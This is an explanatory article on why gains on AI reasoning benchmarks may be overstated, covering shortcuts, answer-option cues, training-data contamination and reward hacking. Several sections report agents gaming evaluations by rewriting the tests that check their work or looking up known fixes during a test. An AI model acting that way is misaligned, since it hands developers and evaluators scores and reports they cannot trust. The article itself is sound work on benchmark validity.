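# Why gains on AI reasoning benchmarks may be overstated: shortcuts, overfitting and reward hacking

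## What a reasoning score measures and how it can mislead

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that AI developers and researchers use to compare models. Reasoning benchmarks pose problems in mathematics, science, logic or programming that should take several steps to solve. Scores on many of them have climbed fast. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to repair real faults in Python software, language models went from 40% to above 80% in a year, according to Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. Such a rise may overstate how much the models' programming has improved, because a model can also earn points through a cue in the question, a remembered solution or a gap in the scoring program.

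### From a score to a skill

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, break a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. The phenomenon is the target skill, which the benchmark's designers want to measure. In the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer. The score is only evidence about the target skill, and construct validity is how good that evidence is. The term comes from psychological testing, where researchers can't directly observe traits such as personality either.

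A score measures a skill only if two conditions hold, which *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) sets out for tests of AI agents. Models should succeed at the task if and only if they have the target skill, and the scoring program should record a success if and only if the model succeeded. GSM8K's metric checks only the final answer, so a model gets the same credit however it reaches the right number. Treating the score as a measure of reasoning therefore assumes that a model can't reach the right number without reasoning. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81% use exact matching at least in part.

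Benchmark designers often don't argue for the assumption. In the same review, only 53% of the benchmark papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers used a generous standard. For instance, they counted an author's suggestion that a design captured users' intentions better. The review includes no papers from after 2024, so it misses most of today's agent benchmarks.

A test can also fail by leaving out part of the skill it is meant to measure, a fault called construct underrepresentation. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) distinguishes this from construct irrelevance, in which something other than the skill affects the score. Score inflation, the part of a score that a model earns without the target skill, is a form of construct irrelevance. Irrelevant factors can also lower a score, as when a model reasons correctly but loses the point because of how it formatted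 the answer.

### How models learn and how a test runs

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, much of it from the web. That collection may include tests that people have posted online. During fine-tuning, which comes next, the model trains further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers.

Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, for a version suited to problems with checkable answers. A verifier, which is a program or model, decides whether the response to a prompt counts as correct, and gives a fixed reward if it does and zero if it doesn't. Benchmarks also use verifiers, so the same kind of flaw can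 reward a bad habit in training and then give it credit in the test.

Recent reasoning models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* links this extra computation to marked improvements in mathematics, coding and science. If a verifier checks only the final answer, muddled steps that end in the right number get the same score as sound ones.

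An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a command line or web search. It runs inside a harness, the software that gives it the task, tools and environment and then scores the result. Anthropic divides this software into an agent harness, which lets the model act, and an evaluation harness, which sets the tasks and grades them. It points out that a test of "an agent" tests the model and harness together. Researchers rely heavily on the transcript, the complete record of a run, because the score alone does not show how the agent reached its result.

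### Shortcuts, overfitting, contamination and reward hacking

In the early 1900s, a horse named Hans drew crowds in Germany by tapping out the answers to sums with a hoof. A commission of thirteen people looked for tricks in 1904 and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied what the horse could see and what the questioner knew. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right (89%) when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 (6%) when he could not. He also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Pfungst concluded that people tensed as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when it came, and that Hans stopped tapping when he saw them relax. His answers at the exhibitions were correct, and there was no fraud.

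Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, list the Clever Hans effect as one of the older names for shortcut learning. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to more challenging conditions. In their toy example, a small neural network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout but does no better than guessing once the shapes move, because it has learned position and ignored shape. Either position or shape would have worked equally well as a rule on the training data. A test with the same layout could not have exposed the problem, however many new pictures it held. In a written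 test, the equivalent of position is a distributional cue, a statistical regularity such as a telltale word or the length of an option. Cues that question writers leave behind are called annotation artifacts.

Geirhos and colleagues reserve "overfitting" for a cruder failure, in which a rule fits the training examples but fails on new ones from the same source. In arguments about benchmarks, the word is used more broadly to mean improvement on a particular test that does not carry over to new tasks of the same kind. This can happen without any training on the test, for example when a developer tries fifty versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score. School testing has the same problem. Daniel Koretz, a specialist in educational measurement, told Education Week (2008) that improvement on the familiar but not on the unfamiliar is score inflation.

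Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It is one cause of overfitting, but finding it does not prove that it raised the model's score, because a model may retain nothing from a page it was trained on only once.

Reward hacking has a formal definition, from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They distinguish the true reward, which tracks what the designer wants, from the proxy reward, which the training program actually computes. Write J₁ and J₂ for the average return that a policy, or way of behaving, earns under each. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

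J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

so that a move from one policy to the other improves the proxy and worsens the real thing. Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. Suppose the proxy pays for the attic alone. Cleaning just the attic then earns 1 by the proxy and 1 in truth, while cleaning the other two rooms earns 0 by the proxy and 2 in truth. If the proxy pays for attic and bedroom, no such reversal exists, even though it still omits the kitchen. In practice the two rewards often rise together early in training, and then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps climbing.

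The definition is very strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that if all policies are considered, including those that act at random, any two reward functions that rank policies differently are hackable unless one of them is constant. Nearly every imperfect measure fails that standard, so the definition is little help in telling decent measures from bad ones. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more discriminating definition. A proxy must correlate with the true reward under some ordinary starting policy, and hacking occurs when optimization breaks the correlation and leaves the true reward lower than at the start.

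Writers on benchmarks use the term more loosely, for any high score or reward that a model earns by a route the task's designer did not intend, whether or not real performance falls. The model does not have to intend it either. NIST, the US standards agency, judges whether a measurement is valid by the evaluator's intent, not by what the model understood. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) add in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that a broken scoring path can produce a misleading score without any strategic behavior.

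### Where the weakness lies

Sorting these routes by location is useful because the location usually decides the repair.

| Location | What goes wrong | Example | Usual terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | The item gives away its answer | The longest option is usually correct | Shortcut, distributional cue |
| Training data | The model met the item before the test | A web page prints the problem with its solution | Contamination |
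| Verifier | The checker accepts answers that do not show the skill | A program passes a few known tests and fails on other inputs | Reward hacking, grader gaming |
| Environment | The agent can reach the answer or alter the scoring | The project's history contains the later repair | Reward hacking, solution contamination |

Overfitting has no row of its own. Repeated tuning against one test can exploit a weakness in any of the four places.

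Other papers use different categories. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also sorts by location, but its four levels are surface features, internal representations, the evaluator and the environment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed rewards from loosely constrained environments, but acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy because the two jointly specify a task. For example, an agent that rewrites the tests meant to check its work exploits both, since the verifier relies on a file that the environment lets the agent edit.

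The names for these problems overlap more than the places where the problems occur. One medical model appeared to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognize which hospital took the scan. Geirhos and colleagues present the case as a shortcut, while Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, classifies it as reward hacking. "Contamination" also has two meanings. It usually refers to training data, but Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, use "solution contamination" for cases where an agent finds the answer during the test.

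Published rates measure different things. Hamin and Edelman give the share of all logged runs that succeeded through cheating, as a lower bound, and get 0.1% to 4.8% depending on the benchmark and the type of cheating. Rogero cites an audit in which one model retrieved a known fix in 63% of its *successful* repairs, and a separate report that another model *attempted* to reward hack in about 80% of its tries, successful or not. Shao and colleagues report 67.0% of runs on one benchmark and 66.7% of tasks on another. Averaging these numbers would be meaningless. None of them shows how many points cheating added to a score either, because an agent that looked up a fix might have found it unaided. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) declined for similar reasons to pool effects across incompatible outcomes in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies on evaluation and safety.

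### Inflated scores, inflated gains and wrong rankings

Complaints about benchmarks often confuse three claims: that a score is too high, that the gain from one model to the next is overstated, and that the models are ranked in the wrong order. Any one of these can be true while another is false. Specialists in school testing encountered this problem early. Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001) found in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* that the traditional ways of validating a test were inadequate for validating gains on it.

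A little algebra shows how the claims come apart. Let s be the share of items that a model solves by skill, and c the success rate of shortcuts on the rest. The score is then

A = s + (1 − s)c.

In an invented example, an old model has s = 0.40 and c = 0.25, the success rate of blind guessing among four options, so it scores 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.55. A new model has s = 0.45 and c = 0.60, so it scores 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.78. The score has risen by 23 points, but skill has risen by only 5. Inflation, the term (1 − s)c, has grown from 15 points to 33.

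If c stays at 0.25 for both models, the new one scores 58.75%, a gain of 3.75 points for 5 points of skill. If c is 0.60 for both, the scores are 76% and 78%, a gain of only 2 points. A constant c multiplies the gain in skill by (1 − c), because the old model was already getting credit through the shortcut for some of the items that the new model solves by skill. The shortcut inflates both scores but shrinks the gain between them. So evidence that a benchmark has shortcuts does not by itself show that progress on it is overstated. For progress to be overstated, c must have risen from one model to the next, though in this example a rise from 0.25 to a little over 0.27 is enough.

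Differences in c between models can change their ranking. A third model with s = 0.55 and c = 0.25 would score about 66%, well below the new model's 78%, despite having more of the skill. This is the reversal Skalse and colleagues describe, with models in place of policies and the benchmark score as the proxy. NIST treats it as a fairness problem, because loopholes in effect penalize models that keep closer to the intent of the instructions. The old and new models show no reversal, since skill and score both rose, but most of the gain is spurious. If c is equal for all models, the ranking is correct apart from chance, but only 16% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

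The formula simplifies by assuming that a model always gets credit when it has the skill to solve a problem, and by combining every kind of shortcut into one number. The larger practical difficulty is that a published score gives only A, not s or c. A score of 78% could come from a model with s = 0.78 and no working shortcut, or from one with s = 0.45 and c = 0.60. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the conditions, as Pfungst did. They can hide the question and see whether the model still beats chance (a partial-input test), change the wording or the numbers (a perturbation test), or cut off an agent's access to the web. Shao and colleagues subtract the score without the shortcut from the score with it and call the difference the Mislead gap. This gap equals (1 − s)c only if the change removes every shortcut and leaves the task equally hard.

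## Cues in questions and answer options

Two papers from 2018 applied the partial-input test, which hides part of each item, to natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The task should be impossible without the premise.

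### How cues get into a dataset

To create SNLI, a large inference dataset, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote three hypotheses: one that followed from the caption (entailment), one that contradicted it, and one that did neither (neutral). *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) describes the workers' habits. To contradict a caption, they often added a negation such as *nobody*, or wrote that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. For a neutral hypothesis, they added a purpose or an adjective that the caption neither confirmed nor ruled out. For entailment, they made the caption vaguer, changing a dog to an animal or dropping exact numbers.

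The instructions probably encouraged some of this. Their example paired "Two dogs are running through a field" with "There are animals outdoors", and *animal* and *outdoors* were both among the five words most characteristic of entailment. The problem is that certain words and lengths appear too often with certain labels, even though no individual sentence is a mistake.

Gururangan and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only words and pairs of neighboring words. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied sources, the figures were about 53% and 35%. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reports a similar experiment on ten datasets. On six of them, a model given only the hypothesis did significantly better than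 always choosing the most common label.

Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found the same kind of cues in hypotheses written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests that different models produce similar cues.

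In a multiple-choice test, the cue is often in the wrong options, called distractors. The test writer has to invent these, often in a hurry, whereas the right answer only has to be true. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) gives an example from the exam for Ukrainian appeal-court judges. The question asks which acts a person under 14 may perform independently, and the options include "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Only the first matches the wording of the Civil Code, so a reader who knows the code can reject the second without seeing the question. This cue is harder to classify than a giveaway word such as *nobody*, because spotting it takes some legal knowledge.

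### Why training picks them up

Training makes a model more likely to give the correct label, and any feature of the text that predicts the label can help it do so. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, calculated how useful a single word can be for predicting the label. The test they used gives a claim, a reason and two candidate warrants, where a warrant is the unstated assumption that links the reason to the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the incorrect one is that they all do.

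A word's applicability as a cue, α, is the number of items in which it appears in one warrant but not the other. Its coverage is ξ = α/n, where n is the number of items in the dataset. Its productivity, π, is the share of those α items in which the warrant containing the word is the right one.

Take an invented set of 100 items. Suppose that *not* appears in exactly one warrant in 60 of them, and that this warrant is correct in 45 of the 60. Coverage is then 0.60 and productivity 45/60 = 0.75. A model that always picks the warrant with *not*, and flips a coin on the other 40 items, gets 45 + 20 = 65 right. With two options, the rule scores

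½ + ξ(π − ½),

so it beats chance whenever productivity is above one half.

In the real dataset, *not* has a coverage of 0.64 and a productivity of 0.61, so the rule would score about 57%. On the test set alone, productivity is 0.52 and the rule would score less than 52%. One word therefore explains little of a high test score, but Niven and Kao found many other cues, including *is*, *do* and *are*, and a model can combine them.

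BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers train further for each task, reached 77% in the best of 20 runs, three points below people without training. Its median was 71.2%. When Niven and Kao gave it only the warrants, without the claims or reasons, its best run reached 71%. They attribute the remaining six points to cues in the reasons (four points) and the claims (two). This breakdown is unreliable because it compares only the best run under each condition. Adding the reasons to the warrants lowered the median from 67.5% to 57.4%.

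The second experiment is much more convincing. It adds a copy of each item with the claim negated and the answer switched, which works because the wrong warrant in each item supports the opposite claim. Every warrant is then right once and wrong once, so no rule based only on the warrants can score above 50%. BERT, trained on the original items, had a median score of 50% on the balanced test and a best run of 53%, so what it had learned in training was of no use once the cues stopped working.

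BERT also relied less on *not* than the weaker models did. Niven and Kao suggest that BERT had learned when to ignore the word and follow subtler cues. If stronger learners find more cues, the gains between models will overstate the improvement in reasoning.

Gururangan and colleagues' data do not show that cues inflated the gains among the leading inference models of 2018. The team split SNLI's test set into items that a classifier that saw only the hypothesis got right ("easy") and wrong ("hard"). The best of three models scored 86.5% overall but 72.7% on the hard items, while the weakest scored 84.7% and 69.4%. The order of the models stayed the same, and the gap between best and weakest grew from 1.8 points to 3.3. All three overall scores were probably too high, but the progress between the models was not overstated. The hard score is not a clean measure of skill either, because the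 cues in those items tend to point to a wrong label.

### From BERT to large language models

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) introduced HANS, an inference test in which three cues do not reliably indicate the right answer. A model might assume that a premise entails any sentence built from its words (lexical overlap), any unbroken stretch of it (subsequence), or any complete phrase in its grammatical structure (constituent). These rules often give the correct label, but the subsequence rule fails on "The authors in front of the senators contacted the artists", which contains "the senators contacted the artists" but does not entail it.

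BERT did well on MultiNLI and poorly on HANS. The 2019 paper concluded that the four models it tested, including BERT, behaved as if they had adopted the three rules. A likely reason, according to *SesameBERT* (2019), is that MultiNLI has too few counterexamples to the lexical overlap rule to stop a model from learning it.

Large language models can rely on such cues even though they usually answer without special training on the test's own dataset. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, a survey by Song, Li and colleagues (2024), describes how a model can pick up preferences for common words and labels during pretraining, false associations during fine-tuning on instructions, or a misleading pattern from the worked examples in its prompt. Many of the studies it reviews found that larger models used shortcuts more.

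In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested eight language models on six kinds of cue, which make up their Shortcut Suite. They took three kinds from HANS and made the other three by altering MultiNLI items. One alteration adds a true but irrelevant negation, such as "and green is not red", to the hypothesis. Another pads the sentences with phrases like "red is red", and the third rewrites the premise in the style of the Bible.

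Without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning, Google's Gemini-Pro scored 76.2% on ordinary items but 47.2% on constituent items where the right answer was "not entailed". GPT-4 scored 80.0% on the same constituent items. LLaMA2-Chat-13B scored 95.9% when the constituent was entailed and 0.8% when it was not, so it was labelling almost every constituent item an entailment.

The results on the altered items are harder to interpret, because some of the loss may come from odd text in general rather than from negation as a cue. GPT-4's score fell from 85.6% to 54.3% with the irrelevant negation, but it also fell from 85.6% to 67.4% with the padding, most of which contains no negation.

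Yuan and colleagues report that asking for a chain of thought notably reduced reliance on shortcuts. On the non-entailed constituent items, it raised GPT-4's score from 80.0% to 94.0%, but GPT-3.5's score fell from 40.2% to 35.3%. The results show that scale alone did not remove the problem in 2024, but these models are several generations old, and the results do not measure how much current models rely on shortcuts.

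### What answer options are worth

A multiple-choice score includes some lucky guesses. If a model is certain of the answer on a share a of the questions and guesses at random among k options on the rest, its accuracy is

acc(k) = a + (1 − a)/k.

This is the earlier formula for a score, with a as the skill and 1/k as the success rate of the shortcut. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026) used it in *ArchitectureIQ* for a benchmark in which models must pick which of several training recipes will produce the best neural network. They rebuilt the questions with two, three, five and ten options, and the formula fitted the results of four models well (R² of at least 0.94). By this formula, a score of 76% on three options corresponds to a skill of a = (3 × 0.76 − 1)/2 = 0.64.

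The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or knows nothing, and that a does not change with the number of options. Partial knowledge violates the first assumption. Suppose a model knows half of the answers and can rule out two of the four options on every other question. It scores 50% + 25% = 75%, and the formula gives a = 0.67, although the true value is 0.50. The formula also cannot correct for a cue in the options that makes guesses better than random.

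Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured how much the options help beyond random guessing. They ran 27 models on 15 benchmarks and compared five formats:

- the options without the question;
- the question and options together;
- the question alone, with a free-form answer;
- the question first, and the options only after the model had reasoned;
- a version in which "none of the above" replaced one option, sometimes the right one.

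Models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they answered freely, and reasoning models generally gained even more. OpenAI's o3 could gain at most 23 points because it already scored 77.3% without options. Random guessing accounts for part of these gains. With four options, guessing on every question it can't answer would raise a model's free-form score F to 0.75F + 0.25 on average, which is 83% for o3. Nearly every model beat this guessing-adjusted score when it could reason over the options.

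When a model gets a question right only with the answer options, one innocent explanation is that it works out an answer, finds that it isn't listed and picks the closest option. This happened in about 23% of such cases for reasoning models. A model can also eliminate options or try each one in the problem. Checking a proposed answer is a real ability, but it is usually easier than producing one, and most users don't give the model answers to choose from.

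The size of the gap also depends on the free-form grader. It accepts a number only if it equals the stored answer rounded to the model's precision, and a formula only if software can show that it is equivalent to the stored one. The grader can therefore reject a correct answer in an unexpected form, whereas with a list of options the model can see which form to use. The 30 to 40 points are best read as an upper estimate of how much shortcuts in the options raise scores.

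Models scored much lower when given only the answer options, without the question. The best model in this format, Qwen3 32B, averaged 13 points above chance, though the margin was far larger on some benchmarks. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, all but one of the reasoning models scored above 80% from the options alone.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, studied this choices-only condition in more detail. They gave 12 models 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (college subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate subjects). Each model answered with and without seeing the question, and with and without reasoning first. All 12 scored well above chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC.

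Reasoning improved the score in 25 of the 36 model-benchmark pairs when the question was present (the paper's introduction gives 27), but in only 15 when it was hidden. Longer reasoning added little to the score when models saw only the options. Most of the benefit of reasoning therefore seems to depend on seeing the question. This is compatible with Raman and colleagues' finding, because options can be far more useful with the question than alone. But it rules out the simplest explanation, that reasoning models score higher mainly because they get more information from the options alone.

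### Filtering out the leaky questions

An obvious fix is to delete every question that a model can answer from the answer options alone. Ovcharov tried this on the Ukrainian exam for judges, a published bank of 11,990 questions with four options each. Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options for each question, eight times, in random order. Haiku got 38.3% right overall and answered 1,419 questions correctly all eight times, compared with 0.2 expected by chance. Ovcharov then removed every question that Haiku had answered correctly at least five times. On the remaining 8,128, Haiku scored 20.4%, which is below chance. But GPT-5.6, which was not used for the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same 8,128 questions from the options alone.

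Some models beat chance merely because they favor one answer position. On the remaining questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered A 92% of the time, and A was correct 29% of the time. Ovcharov calculated the accuracy each model would get from its position preferences alone by summing q × g over all positions, where q is how often the model picks a position and g is how often the correct answer is there. Any accuracy above this figure comes from the content of the options.

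| Model | Options only | Position habit alone | Excess (points) | Question and options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 | 95.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.7% | 24.2% | +1.5 | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 | 42.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (used as the filter) | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 | 57.5% |

The last column comes from a sample of 400 questions. Of 18 models that had no part in the filtering, two more had a large excess: Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.0 points) and GPT-5.4 (10.5). The other 14 gained at most 3.1 points. Because a few strong models gain a lot from the answer options and most gain little, this exam could make gains between models look too large.

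Memorization could also explain these results, since the question bank has been public since July 2024. To check, Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked models to reproduce it, which they could not do from legal knowledge alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact words in 8.6% of cases, so it may have seen some of the bank. But it was no better at answering those questions from the options than it was at answering the others, and the same was true of GPT-5.4. The check did not cover GPT-5.6.

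Gururangan and colleagues warned in 2018 that filtering might not work. Deleting every contradiction that contains *no* makes the word a sign of the other two labels. Something similar happened with Haiku: the option it favors is now wrong more often than it would be by chance.

Rewriting the distractors did not produce a neutral test either. When Ovcharov replaced them with correct answers to other questions, Sonnet 4.6's options-only score on 197 items fell from 38.6% to 16.8%. A model that reliably avoids the right answer is still responding to a cue, and anyone who knew this could use the cue in reverse to find the right answer.

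### Inferring the hidden question

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger object to treating it as a flaw whenever a model answers correctly from the options alone. The model might infer the question and then answer it. In one of their examples, the options are oil, coal, trees and aluminum. The model guesses that the question asks for a renewable resource and picks trees, which requires some of the knowledge the question was meant to test.

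Researchers examined 180 chains of thought on ARC from three models. Some relied on shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, eliminated false statements, looked for patterns or guessed the hidden question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if its answer was right and 9% of the time if its answer was wrong. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%.

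These percentages are limited evidence that models infer the question before choosing an answer, because a correct choice makes a matching question likely in either order. Someone who picks trees as the odd one out, and then makes up a question to fit, will probably also arrive at "Which of these is renewable?" The written reasoning may not show which came first either, although it passed several checks, including one with planted cues such as a duplicated option.

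*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) applied this distinction in an audit of 12 benchmarks. Three strong models saw only the answer options, chose an answer and guessed the question. A language model then judged whether the guess matched the original question. A question counted as having a shortcut only if the models answered correctly and guessed a different question. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, success from the options alone was 83%, but 6% of questions had a shortcut by this definition.

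The 6% probably understates how many questions contain a cue. Raman and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Turner and Kurzeja in which a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no rules, scored almost 80% on TruthfulQA without reading the questions. A decision tree does not infer a missing question, so it had to rely on the answer options. Even if a language model can find the answer by reconstructing the question, models can still use the cue instead.

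Under the narrow definition, shortcuts hardly affected the comparison between models. Removing the flagged questions left all ten models in the audit in the same order and lowered GPT-5's average from 87.8% to 87.7%. Questions that the definition leaves out could still distort the ranking.

The second part of the reply is that a model that *can* answer without the question may still use the question when it has it. This is clearly true logically, and it greatly affects what a choices-only score implies. GPT-5.6 answered 95.8% of the Ukrainian questions correctly when shown both the question and the options, and 51.5% when shown the options alone. In the worst case, it has no other way to solve the questions it can answer from the options. Its skill would then account for only about 44% of the questions, compared with 42% for Sonnet 4.6 by the same subtraction, and almost all of GPT-5.6's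 22-point lead would be spurious.

Suppose instead that reading the options works equally often on questions the model can solve properly and on those it can't. The formula is then A = s + (1 − s)c, where A is the published score, s is the share of questions the model solves properly, and c is the options-only score. This gives s = 0.91 for GPT-5.6 and 0.62 for Sonnet, so their published scores would be too high by about 4 and 12 points. The real lead would be 30 points, which is larger than the published one, because a model that already solves nearly everything has few questions left on which a shortcut could help.

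A second law exam helps to choose between these cases. In the four-option part of LEXam, which comes from Swiss university exams, every option refers to numbered statements in the question, as in "i and iii". These options mean nothing without the question, and GPT-5.6 and Sonnet both scored 22.8% from the options alone, slightly below chance. With the question, GPT-5.6 scored 80.8% and Sonnet 64.2%. This lead of nearly 17 points on a test without the cue makes the worst case implausible, though the two exams cover different law in different languages.

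### Free-form answers and delayed options

LEXam's format prevents the leak without filtering, but it suits only questions that can be built around a list of statements. For other formats, Ovcharov recommends publishing each model's options-only score, corrected for position habit, beside its ordinary score. Anyone who still wants to filter should use several models from different companies and expect to keep fewer questions.

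Adding distractors can make the answer options less revealing, but it can also introduce errors. MMLU-Pro expanded MMLU's four options to ten, with language models writing the new ones. Raman and colleagues found that most models could then infer less from the options alone, but reasoning models could still exploit them. According to the *BenchMarker* audit, the share of questions with a distractor that was also correct rose from 10% to 22%. In one question, the right answer is "zero", and a supposedly wrong option, "does not change", means the same thing.

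A free-form test removes the answer options. A program can check a number or a formula, but checking an answer in words against a reference answer usually requires a language model. Chandak and colleagues argued for this method, called answer matching, in 2025. Raman and colleagues chose not to rely on such graders because they may introduce their own biases.

Many questions also can't be converted to free-form. "Which of the following is true?" makes no sense without the options, and when Raman and colleagues filtered out questions with such wording, only 7,130 of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 remained. A free-form test doesn't stop models from recalling memorized answers, which researchers check for in other ways, such as changing the numbers in a problem.

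Showing a model the answer options only after it has reasoned keeps grading simple. In Raman and colleagues' experiments, multiple choice remained a good guide to free-form performance as long as the model did all its reasoning before being given the options. But most reasoning models start reasoning again when the options appear. Qwen3 was an exception because the experimenters could switch off its reasoning for that step.

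Some models also lost correct answers at that step. Qwen2.5 32B followed a correct free-form answer with the wrong letter 67.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% for Llama 3 8B. Raman and colleagues therefore gave credit if either the free-form answer or the letter was right. Otherwise, Qwen2.5 would have lost marks for failing to match its own answers to the listed options.

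## Test answers in the training data

Even when a question has no answer options to provide clues, a model may have seen the answer in training. This contamination raises a score only if the model retains something useful from it and could not have solved the question otherwise. Finding contamination is therefore much easier than estimating how many points it added.

### How test items get in

According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), people quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets, so a developer can't keep a benchmark out of the training data just by blocking its original page. Even a benchmark with restricted access can enter the training data indirectly, for example when a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an older one that was exposed to the items. Other benchmarks consist of material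 that was already public. SWE-bench, for example, takes its tasks from open-source projects, which publish the human-written fix alongside the bug report.

Training data can also contain semantic duplicates of test items, which have the same content in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and Grietzer (2026) searched the training corpus of Olmo, a family of open models, and found semantic duplicates of 76% of the CodeForces test set (programming contests) and of every item in MBPP (short Python exercises). When they fine-tuned models on such duplicates at realistic contamination rates, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points even on items of the same benchmark that had no duplicate in the training set, though the effect varied between benchmarks. The gains mostly did not carry over to similar benchmarks, so the models had overfitted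 without training on verbatim copies of the test.

Synthetic data makes it harder to separate training on test items from training on similar problems. A developer can have a model write thousands of practice problems in the style of a benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this "benchmaxxing" and distinguishes it from training on the test items themselves. But if one of those problems rewords a test item, it is a semantic duplicate, whether or not the developer knows.

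Some developers may include test items on purpose, but outsiders can rarely prove it. A model that reproduces a test set in its original order has probably trained on a copy of the whole file. A careless web crawl could have picked up that file as easily as a developer could have added it deliberately.

### Checking the text and questioning the model

The oldest check looks for text that the benchmark and the training data share. A developer splits both into overlapping runs of words and removes any training document that shares too many runs with a test item. This catches verbatim copies but misses most rewordings. Translation can also hide a copy, a problem that *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) studies in Arabic. Comparing embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as numbers, can catch some reworded or translated copies. Both methods require the training data,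 which most leading companies don't publish.

Outsiders have to test the model itself instead. If a model assigns an unusually high probability to the exact wording of a test item, it may have trained on that item. This signal is weak in modern models because the probabilities for seen and unseen text overlap heavily. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, adds that later reinforcement learning can erase the signal. Many commercial models don't provide these probabilities.

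A more direct check is to give the model the start of a question and see whether it can reproduce the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, did this with MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, completed 54.6% of the problems word for word. From the same partial text, it correctly answered 53.6% of the 500 problems. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8% and correctly answered 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set, Qwen completed no problems word for word and correctly answered 2%.

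The newer set, AIME 2025, is an essential control because the end of a question can be predictable. This mathematics competition was held after developers had collected the training data for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Given the first 80% of each question, Qwen still completed 5 of the 30 problems exactly, and Llama completed 3. Given the first 60%, neither model completed any.

The check also misses contamination when a model has learned from a problem but can't recite it, or has seen only a reworded version. Ulurmak and Kurban conclude that no single method covers every kind of contamination. None of these methods measures how many points contamination adds to a model's score.

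### A new test of equal difficulty

Researchers can measure how many points a model gains from having seen the test answers in training by writing a second test that no model has seen. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da et al., 2024) did this for GSM8K, the set of school math word problems. Its version, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems, all written by people without help from a language model.

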